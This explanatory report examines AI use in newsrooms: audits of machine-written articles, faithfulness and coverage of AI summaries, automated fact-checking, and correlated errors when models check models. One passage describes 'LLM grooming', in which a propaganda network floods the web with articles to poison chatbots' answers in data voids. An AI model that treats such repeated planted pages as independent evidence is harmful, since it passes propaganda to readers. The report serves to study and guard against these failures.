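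Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, said in CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that the model does hallucinate and is most likely to get quotations wrong. She said the checks had caught every error before publication in the desk's first six weeks or so. An anonymous staff member told the Post that the newspaper's AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story. Nobody has published a count of the errors, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The desk could answer the question by logging each correction that Newman and the reporters make.

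The best argument for the desk is the reporting it makes possible. Atassi says the desk has given reporters an extra day a week in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, spent time at kitchen tables with farmers and residents who feared losing their land to industry. She also used the desk to turn her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. She says she still decides what the news is. The newspaper now covers suburbs it had largely abandoned when it closed its outlying offices.

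How much time reporters gain depends on how many stories the newspaper expects. Atassi told CJR that reporters were producing the same number as before, and Quinn said that raising output was not the goal. But according to the Post, reporters in the three counties must now file four stories a day. Both accounts could be true if most of the four are rewritten press releases, but a reporter with four stories due has little time to interview people in person.

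Critics inside the newsroom worry that it will become a "content farm" and that young journalists will never learn to write. One said they had been marked down in a performance review for not using AI enough. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies journalism and computing at Northwestern University, told the Post that readers could learn what happened in their community but miss why it mattered. Working out a story's main point is part of writing it, so a reporter who gives her notes to AI may miss a chance to notice gaps in her reporting, such as not knowing why a pool is closing.

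By April, the newspaper's website was also making cartoon videos with AI. Mahadevan and Holan reported in Poynter's newsletter that Quinn defended the videos by saying the site lacked the resources to make them any other way. The same shortage limits how much editing the written drafts can get. Short items need editing too. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment with 150-word AI-written news summaries in which an error got through despite the guardrails.

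### Fifty-two stories in a day

Quartz, a business news site, published at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026 under the name of one person, Cris Tolomia. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates the daily output at about 20,000 words, or some 385 words an article. The subjects included dog breeds, energy, drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. Most of the site's articles are rewrites of other outlets' material. Waugh infers heavy use of AI from the volume and from a detection service, which rated one feature as entirely machine-written. He does not report an error rate.

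An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, which leaves 9.2 minutes for each of 52 stories. Suppose a story contains 15 claims that someone should check, and each takes two minutes. Checking one story then takes 30 minutes, and checking all 52 takes 26 hours. In general:

share of claims that one person can check = T / (n × c × t), up to a maximum of 1

T is the working time in minutes, n the number of stories, c the number of claims in each story and t the minutes needed per claim. For Quartz, the formula gives 480 / (52 × 15 × 2), or 31%, assuming Tolomia does nothing else all day. A Cleveland reporter with four stories a day has two hours for each, which leaves 90 minutes for reporting after a 30-minute check.

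The two minutes per claim is an assumption. Someone who only compares a rewrite with the original article might need 30 seconds per claim. That would take seven and a half minutes per story, leaving less than two minutes to choose the story, prompt the model and publish the result. It would also check only whether the rewrite matches the original, so it would miss any mistakes in the original. Other staff could share the work, but they would need to spend more than two full working days checking each day of Tolomia's output.

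A model speeds up writing much more than it speeds up verification. Suppose a reporter needs an hour to write a story and half an hour to check it, so she can finish about five a day. If a model cuts the writing to five minutes and she still checks for half an hour, she can finish about 13. To publish 52 a day, she would have to cut the checking to about four minutes per story.

### How much machine-written news gets published

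Few newspapers say which articles a model wrote, so researchers estimate the share with AI-text detectors. For the audit behind the 9.1% figure, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed.

The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. But heavy use was concentrated in a minority of the smaller papers. The median small paper had 2.9% of its articles flagged, and some had none. Russell and colleagues had circulation figures for only about half of the articles, and most of those figures were from 2019.

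AI use also varied by subject. Pangram's average AI score was highest for weather, at 27.7%, and much lower for crime and war. Advance Publications, which owns the Plain Dealer, used AI in 81% of its weather articles well before the rewrite desk opened. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English.

In the audit's opinion study of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion articles that summer, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Guest writers such as politicians and executives wrote many of the flagged opinion articles, while regular columnists hardly used AI. The share may have grown since then at the *Journal*, which now lets opinion authors write with AI without telling readers, according to *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*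 (Dupré, 2026).

Many flagged articles seem to have started from real material. Among those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one such quotation that Pangram classified as human-written. AI-written text also reaches reporters from outside the newsroom. An article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that Pangram classified as human-written contained a quotation it classified as AI-written, which the source had probably supplied in that form.

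Ansari and colleagues found a similar trend using three other detectors on more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. They counted an article only if at least two detectors flagged it. At local outlets, the share of opinion articles that were fully machine-written was about ten times higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The earlier share was very low, however, and some flagged items elsewhere in the sample were simple templates for weather forecasts and advertisements.

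More recent figures for newspapers are scarce. In June 2026 the audit's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to 12 June and ran the whole collection through a newer version of Pangram. Its update log gives no new overall share, so the 9.1% estimate still describes the summer of 2025. A separate snapshot from June 2026, Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai*, found signs of AI authorship on 9% of sampled websites. That figure covers the whole web, including pages too old for a model to have written.

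### Errors in the flagged articles

Russell and colleagues also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found hallucinations in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Given the sample sizes, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for human-written ones, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

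The audit calls any factual error a "hallucination", so human-written articles can contain them too. The checkers did not have the reporters' notes and could not always tell where an error began. For instance, an AI-flagged article in the *LA Sentinel* quoted someone saying that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The true figure is 19%. A model may have invented the number, or the speaker may have got it wrong. The same article called Donald Trump the "former president" in 2025, when he was in office, a mistake that a model could easily pick up from older training text.

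Human-written articles probably still contained most of the errors because they were far more common. If the two samples are typical, about 4.5% of all the articles in the audit were human-written and contained at least one error, compared with about 2.1% that were AI-generated and contained at least one.

The gap also does not prove that models caused all the extra errors. A newspaper may rely heavily on AI because it has few editors, who would miss more mistakes in human-written articles too. The AI-generated articles may also have covered subjects with more dates and statistics to get wrong.

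But editing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Suppose models add no errors, well-edited newsrooms make a mistake in 4% of their articles, and hurried newsrooms make one in 45%. To reproduce the audit's results, hurried newsrooms would have to publish about 90% of the AI-generated articles but only 2.4% of the human-written ones, and make mistakes in nearly half of the articles they write without AI. A fairer test would compare AI-generated and human-written articles on the same subject from the same newspaper, and record how long someone spent editing each.

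One of the audit's examples does point to weak editing. In an article about its own history, the *Advocate-Messenger* in Kentucky said it prints five days a week. It prints twice a week, and anyone on its staff could have caught the error without looking it up.

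## Summaries, headlines and alerts

Once the editors have approved the pool article, the website needs a headline and perhaps a few bullet points, and the app needs an alert. A model can write all of these in seconds from text that a reporter and an editor have already checked. The short versions can still be wrong, because shortening removes words that kept the article accurate and joins facts that the article kept separate.

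### How a correct article becomes a misleading summary

Suppose the council's survey has finally arrived, and the article includes this invented paragraph:

> The council will close the swimming pool on 30 September unless it wins a government grant. Its leader, Ann Marsh, said repairs could cost up to £2.4 million, but the council's own survey puts them at £1.4 million. The swimming club has accused the council of neglecting the boiler. Marsh denies this. In 2019 a chlorine leak closed the pool for a week.

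A model might produce any of these summaries:

- Faithful: The pool will close on 30 September unless the council wins a grant. Marsh says repairs could cost up to £2.4 million, but a survey puts them at £1.4 million.
- Unfaithful: The council will close the pool on 30 September after a chlorine leak. It neglected the boiler, and repairs will cost £2.4 million.
- True but misleading: Marsh says repairs to the pool could cost up to £2.4 million. The swimming club has accused the council of neglecting the boiler.

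The unfaithful summary drops the condition about the grant. It presents a 2019 leak as new and links it to the closure as if one had caused the other. It also states the club's accusation and Marsh's estimate as facts. Hagar and colleagues found the same attribution drift in answers about documents.

Every sentence of the misleading summary is true. But a reader would think that nobody disputes the £2.4 million figure and that the council has no answer to the accusation. The summary also omits that a grant could save the pool.

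Qualifiers are easy to lose because a sentence usually reads well without them. The headline "Pool to close in September" has 26 characters, while "Pool to close in September unless council wins grant" has 52. A model limited to 40 characters has to shorten the second headline, and the condition is the easiest part to remove. Spoken hedges may be especially likely to be cut because they look like filler. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising transcripts of Japanese health videos tended to remove conversational hedges more than formal ones.

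### Scoring what a summary keeps

Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of a summary in three steps:

1. A person or a model splits the summary into single claims.
2. The same person or another model looks for each claim in the article and labels it supported or unsupported.
3. The score is the share of claims that the article supports.

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

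The misleading summary scores 100% because both of its claims are supported. Leaving out the survey doesn't lower the score, because the summary contains no sentence about the survey to test. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) explicitly count a sentence as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details. Under such a rule, "the pool will close on 30 September" might pass even though it doesn't mention the grant.

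To catch omissions, the scorer has to start from the article. An editor lists the facts that any short version must keep, and then looks for each of them in the summary:

coverage = essential facts kept / essential facts in the article

Faithfulness is a form of precision, and coverage is a form of recall. Hagar and colleagues used precision and recall for news leads. For the pool article, the editor might list the closing date with its condition, Marsh's estimate with her name, and the survey's figure.

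| Summary | Claims supported | Essential facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfaithful | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| True but misleading | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

She also needs a rule that the accusation may appear only with Marsh's denial. The faithful summary includes neither, which the rule allows, but the misleading one includes only the accusation.

A summary's coverage score, the share of an article's facts that it keeps, depends heavily on who lists those facts. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted the factual claims from articles. Gemma found an average of 14 per article and GPT-4o found 22. A summary that kept seven claims would score 50% against a list of 14 but 32% against a list of 22. According to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), it is practically impossible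 to draw up a definite list of necessary facts for a model's answers in general. The task is easier for a reporter, who knows her own article and can name its three essential facts when she files it. Yu and colleagues used this kind of measure and found that adapted articles kept about 75% of the essential information.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to automate the search for omissions. Their program changes one fact in the source, for example the survey's £1.4 million to £1.9 million, and leaves the summary alone. A model then computes how probable the same summary is given each version:

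Δ = ℓ(summary | article) − ℓ(summary | altered article)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary includes £1.4 million, the altered article makes the summary less probable, so Δ is large. If the summary leaves the figure out, Δ should be close to zero.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary of each pair contained a fact and the other omitted it. Given a random summary of each kind, the program identified the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best rival method reached 64%. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the score, and after the researchers corrected for this, the success rate fell to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to specify which fact to look for, so the program cannot replace the reporter's list.

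### Results on news articles

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully the AI built into web browsers summarizes political news. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in three browsers and saved each browser's summary. GPT-5.5 split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out the remaining 14.7%.

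| Browser | Sentences supported | Sentences contradicted | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best average, but Comet produced far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. A newsroom has to correct a summary if even one sentence is wrong, so the last column may be more useful to an editor than the average.

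A sentence that the article doesn't support can still be true. The researchers examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 163 that the article did not fully support. In 39 of these, the browser had added correct background, used text from elsewhere on the page or, in one case, corrected the article's own mistake. Another 51 had attribution errors, often because the browser had merged speakers. One article attributed details of planned immigration raids, including the number of agents (200), to a rights advocate, and the summary attributed them to local officials as well. Another article reported that Donald Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley, and the summary changed "few" to "none".

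Nine of the 880 sentences, about 1%, were entirely made up. Each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained one.

The method is stricter than scoring each claim separately, because a sentence with four facts fails if one of them is wrong. It also relies on GPT-5.5 to label the sentences. The model's labels matched the human labels for 94% of the 880 sentences, although two human annotators initially agreed on only 87% of the sentences they both labelled.

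These results look much better than those of the EBU test, in which 45% of answers had a significant problem. But the assistants in that test had to find their own sources, while the browsers already had the article.

Xia and colleagues measured tone but did not score omissions. Summaries were usually calmer than the articles. About 35% of negative articles received more neutral summaries, while 9% of neutral articles received negative ones. The researchers read 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three browsers. In these summaries, criticism was generally more prominent and much of the mitigating context was missing. In a separate case, an article began with a fire that was under control, while the summaries began with a fire breaking out. A faithfulness score would not penalise any of these changes if the facts were right.

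The browsers also toned down articles unevenly, doing so for 41% of those that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that criticised them. The researchers attribute at least part of this gap to the articles themselves, because praise is often in the framing, which a summary can drop, while criticism is often the substance of the story. Toning down an article can itself misrepresent it, particularly if it is an opinion column whose readers need to know how strongly the writer feels.

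### Who could stop a bad summary

Newsrooms that publish AI summaries have given their editors different amounts of control over them. In early 2025, Bloomberg News began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of most stories. By the end of March, it had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025). On 26 March, for instance, the summary of an accurate article about President Trump's car tariffs got the timing of tariffs wrong. The Washington Times (2025) reports that another summary wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans.

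Bloomberg responded that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared. But staff told Darcy (2025), in *Bloomberg and the Bots*, that they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. Even at a 99% success rate, a newsroom that publishes 400 summaries a day would still publish four bad ones. Being able to remove a summary helps only if somebody reads it, and the three dozen corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

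On 3 March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, introduced Insights, a tool for the newspaper's opinion articles. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, the tool estimated where an article fell on the political spectrum, summarised it and added other views. The newspaper told readers that its editorial staff did not create the analysis.

A day later the newspaper removed Insights from a column by Gustavo Arellano, who had urged the city of Anaheim not to forget the Ku Klux Klan's role in its history. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes the AI note that led to the removal. According to the note, local accounts sometimes presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

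TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes a later column in which Arellano pointed out that many news reports left out the note's last four words. Those words make the note read more like a criticism of the local accounts than a defence of the Klan. The journalists who shortened it made the same kind of omission that models make. An editor could have fixed the ambiguous sentence in a minute, but the newspaper published it without an editor's review.

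The *Washington Post* knew about problems with its AI podcast tool before launching it on 10 December 2025. In "Your Personal Podcast", two AI hosts discuss roughly four stories chosen to suit the listener. The *Post*'s head of product told Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, that one model turns a story into a script and a second checks the script for accuracy. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the product team also built a scoring algorithm that covered accuracy and attribution.

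*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours of the launch, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, as well as passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. A follow-up, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025), describes the internal tests. In three rounds, testers judged between 68% and 84% of scripts unfit to publish. These figures overstate the share with serious errors, because testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. But the internal review also concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended a launch, with a label warning of possible errors.

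Shortly before the launch, the *Post*'s chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, told Morrissey in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy* that people in the media often treat a slight error as the end of the world, while technology people do not. The staff's union asked why it should support a technology held to a lower standard than the newspaper's articles, which the *Post* corrects when they are wrong. A note in the app advised listeners to check the podcast against its sources, but people often choose a podcast because they don't want to read the articles. In May 2026, Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* still described the *Post* as experimenting with the format.

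Publishers had no chance to check Apple's summaries of their news alerts before readers saw them. Software on the iPhone condensed alerts that newsrooms had already sent, then displayed the summaries as if they came from the newsrooms' own apps. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) describes a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister that became "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists other false alerts under the BBC's logo, including claims that Luke Littler had won a darts final before it took place and that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

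Apple's software changed the text after the BBC's editors had finished, so more careful editing could not have prevented these errors. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster, which could only complain, did so in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer. After more criticism, it suspended the feature for news apps in the middle of that month. The summaries returned with iOS 26 later in 2025. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that users of a test version had to turn the summaries on and saw a red warning that summarization might change a headline's meaning.

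### What the checks cost

Suppose a newsroom publishes 400 AI summaries a day, and 20 of them have a serious flaw. An editor needs three minutes to read an article and check its summary, and she notices four out of five flaws.

| Check | Staff time per day | Flawed summaries that readers see |
|---|---|---|
| An editor approves every summary | 20 hours | About 4 |
| An editor reads a random 40 after publication | 2 hours | 20, of which she corrects one or two |
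| Software copies sentences instead of rewriting | Little | Mostly ones with omissions or missing context |
| No AI summary for the most sensitive fifth of articles | Little, but 80 articles have no summary | About 16, if flaws are equally common in all subjects |

Approving every summary takes two and a half full shifts. If the person who edited an article also approves its summary, she may need only 30 seconds because she already knows the article. All the summaries would then take the newsroom a little over three hours.

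An editor could approve personalised podcasts if the newsroom's software wrote one script per story and used it in every episode. Reading 100 two-minute scripts would take less than four hours, whereas checking a six-minute episode for each of 10,000 listeners would mean 1,000 hours of audio a day. The newsroom would have to give up versions of a story tailored to each listener, or approve those too.

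Sampling after publication stops very few errors, but it helps measure how common they are. After 30 days the editor has read 1,200 summaries, enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%. She can then decide whether to change the prompt or switch the tool off. A newsroom could do the same before launch, as the *Post* did, if it were willing to act on a bad result.

As with quotations, copying keeps the wording intact but can lose the context. The software could copy the swimming club's accusation and leave out the next sentence, "Marsh denies this." Copied text can also be clumsy, and some sentences make no sense out of context. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) tests a compromise for summarizing several news articles: software selects claims from the sources, and a model then rewrites only those claims. The system scored 0.91 out of 1 on one measure of faithfulness, while a model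 that wrote the whole summary itself scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on three faithfulness measures. The system filters its output with software related to the software that scored it, so its score may be inflated.

Leaving out sensitive subjects reduces the harm from errors more than it reduces the number of errors. Xia and colleagues found little difference between subjects. The share of supported sentences ranged from 80.7% for articles on guns to 85.7% for articles on courts. A ban on crime and politics would have stopped Apple's alerts about Mangione and Netanyahu, but not those about the sportsmen Littler and Nadal. A newsroom would do better to define sensitivity by what an article contains, such as a death, an accusation or a claim about somebody's private life.

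An editor could also combine the checks by approving summaries of the 80 most sensitive articles, which takes four hours, and sampling a tenth of the others after publication, which takes about an hour and a half. For the approvals, she could use the questions in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which include whether a summary presents a tentative claim as certain and whether it omits words such as "may". She would also need the reporter's list of essential facts. The pool article would count as sensitive because it contains an accusation against the council, so she could restore Marsh's denial before readers saw the summary.

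## Fact-checking with a model

A faithful summary of what Ann Marsh says will still mislead readers if she is wrong. Suppose she defends the closure at a council meeting: "Nobody likes closing a pool. This one has lost money every year since 2019, and it costs more to run than any other in the county. If we keep it open, council tax will go up." A fact-checker can check her statement with software that works in six stages, most of which appear in the survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024).

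| Stage | With Marsh's speech | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find checkable claims | Keep the losses and the running costs, drop the opinion and the forecast | The transcript has a wrong figure, or a claim runs over two sentences and gets lost |
| Rank them | Put the comparison with other pools first | The software can't tell what matters in this town |
| Retrieve evidence | Search earlier fact-checks, the web and the council's accounts | The accounts are not online, the claim is too new, or every page found repeats Marsh |
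| Compare | Set each claim beside the passages found | A passage about another year or another pool looks like a match |
| Give a verdict | True, false or not enough evidence | The model decides without evidence, or fails to decide when it has enough |
| Explain | Write the reasons and cite sources | The cited page does not support the reasons |

Errors in one step carry into later steps. If the search returns the accounts of the wrong pool, a model may compare them with Marsh's claim correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

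### Finding claims worth checking

Fact-checking organisations have had the most success with the first two stages, after which a person takes over. Full Fact, a British charity, trained a version of BERT, an older Google language model, to label sentences by type. The software removes those that can't be verified, such as predictions, which cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. It then scores each remaining claim by how likely it is to be worth investigating, and fact-checkers see the top claims every morning, grouped by topic. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes how the tool flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which then published a correction.

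Fifteen members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network answered surveys before and after using an Arabic version of these tools in 2024. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), 13 of them said it had made their work significantly faster. Twelve could now check speeches in real time and publish the results shortly afterwards, which seven of them could not do at all before. Full Fact was evaluating its own product. More than 25 organisations had used it, so those that found it less helpful may not have answered. The network lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding, and its members went back to monitoring by hand.

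Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools* describes similar work at Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that processes thousands of claims with language models. It argues that models are reliable for sorting and summarising claims but dangerous for deciding whether those claims are true. Ordinary newsrooms have been slower to adopt such tools. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, reports that journalists often stay with familiar products such as Google because in-house verification tools take a long time to learn.

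### Live fact-checking in Norway

NRK and TV2, Norway's two main public broadcasters, hoped to automate fact-checking of live debates before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Each hired an outside company to develop the technology. For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed the responsible managers before and after the election.

NRK first imagined checking politicians continuously and showing viewers the results. It then reduced the plan to an internal tool that presenters could consult during a broadcast. Even this did not work, mainly because the system could not tell which claims were relevant. NRK's AI manager estimated that one debate contains perhaps 300 claims, of which journalists would want to check three. TV2 had planned a service that viewers could use on their phones during broadcasts. Its manager said the technology "was simply not good enough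 for us to use it for anything".

When only three claims in 300 are useful, even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. If it caught all three and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other 297, the presenter would receive 18 claims, 15 of them useless, while running a debate. As with news leads, a claim's importance often depends on something outside the text, such as the next morning's council vote on the closure.

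NRK had a similar problem with TikTok. It had hoped to look for misleading narratives in 10,000 videos, but its manager pointed out that staff couldn't review 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand any more than they could watch all the videos. The project instead measured which candidates attracted the most engagement.

Reisjå and Løvlie give no error rates for either broadcaster's system, so it is unclear how accurate the verdicts would have been. The Arab fact-checkers did check claims live, probably because their software only had to suggest claims, and people with more time than a presenter decided which ones to pursue.

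### Evidence that repeats the claim

Once someone has chosen a claim, the software has to find evidence. If it finds none, a well-designed system can report that. A search that returns several pages repeating the claim is more dangerous, because a model may count the copies as separate sources.

Propagandists create such pages deliberately. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. Lawfare, an American national security site, calls the tactic "LLM grooming". It works best in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

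The test by NPR and NewsGuard, published in August 2026, measured how well chatbots handle false narratives spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies. According to Huo, the researchers chose 15 that had been spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the falsehood was true, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a historic site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

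NPR checked whether each chatbot answer began by correcting the falsehood, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and anything else counted as muddled. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and all six did so for the question about the monastery. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports complete failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%).

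The comparison favoured the search engines, because a results page passed if it had even one relevant link, however far down, that did not simply repeat the falsehood. But muddled chatbot answers didn't count as failures either. With only 15 narratives, the gap is also less certain than the number of answers suggests. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's mostly debunked the falsehoods, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that such questions are rare, which may be true among the public, but checking rumours of this kind is part of a reporter's job.

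One of the muddled answers relied on a false source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. A reporter who searched *Le Point*'s own site would have found the problem sooner.

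Chatbots also do better when a human fact-checker has already checked the claim. In a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel cites, models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of the others. No fact-checker has covered the running costs of Marsh's pool, so a chatbot checking that claim would not have this advantage.

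### Tests on professional fact-checkers' cases

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger benefit from earlier fact-checks. The researchers gave 15 models, the newest from early 2025, more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for the six ratings. Standard models without outside information scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model scored 0.90.

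Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the right summary was among the six that the system retrieved, so a model mainly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. This is useful when a politician repeats an old falsehood, and a newsroom with an archive of fact-checks could set up the same system. The result doesn't show that a model can judge a new claim, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news.

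*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read evidence when they don't have to search for it. The models judged 300 claims from a collection of professional fact-checks. For each claim, they received a packet of short evidence items, some about that claim and some written for other claims. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave the right verdict on 186 claims, or 62%. A version three times its size got only 156 right, mostly because it answered "not enough information" much more often.

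One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, which was scored as correct, and the larger model did not. For a newspaper about to print both names, the larger model's answer is the better one. A leading commercial model would probably score higher than the models tested, which were all small enough to run on one machine and had their reasoning switched off.

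Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the items about each claim, leaving only those written for other claims. The smaller Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 27 of these verdicts were right. It may have memorized the answers in training or picked up a hint from a related item, so a right verdict doesn't prove that the model had good evidence for it.

The researchers also tested a system that used some model calls to propose quotations as evidence and another call, the auditor, to judge them. Without the proper evidence, one version rejected the claim that a year as a vegan saves 365 animals by quoting an item about a prank website called React 365. Ordinary software had confirmed that the quotation was in the packet, but a fact-checker who read it would have seen at once that it concerned an unrelated story.

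A model's explanation needs the same scrutiny as its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 with that of human fact-checkers on scientific claims. Only 10% to 19% of the models' lines of reasoning matched a human's. Many of the others were valid alternatives, but 13% to 20% of the total were unacceptable. Citations need checking too. Huo mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

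### Checking a model's draft with another model

Drafts written by a model need checking, and a newsroom may be tempted to use a model for that too. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a summarising test run by the company Vectara. In October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on this test, and some older models did better. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed.

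Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and the first check catches 70.

| | Independent second check | Second check with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after the first check | 30 | 30 |
| Share of these that the second check catches | 70% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 21 | 6 |
| Errors left | 9 | 24 |

In general:

errors left = N × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

N is the number of errors, a is the share that the first check catches, and b is the share of the remaining errors that the second check catches. The value of b can be far below the second tool's own test score. If the first check catches 70 of 100 errors, and the overlapping check catches 64 of those 70 and 6 of the other 30, the overlapping check catches 70% overall, the same as the independent check. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate for both, although b is only 20% for the overlapping check. To find b, a newsroom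 has to run both checks on drafts with known errors and measure what share of the first check's misses the second one catches.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, weaker models' grades were too high because shared mistakes counted as correct.

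Multiple-choice questions mostly test what a model has learned, so a checker that can read the source document might share fewer of the writer's mistakes. The models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested had evidence to read, but two from different companies, the larger Qwen and Google's Gemma, still made very similar errors. There were 124 claims that both models got wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The paper's totals imply that at least 87 of those 115 verdicts were "not enough information". Such errors would take up a newsroom's time but wouldn't put a falsehood into print.

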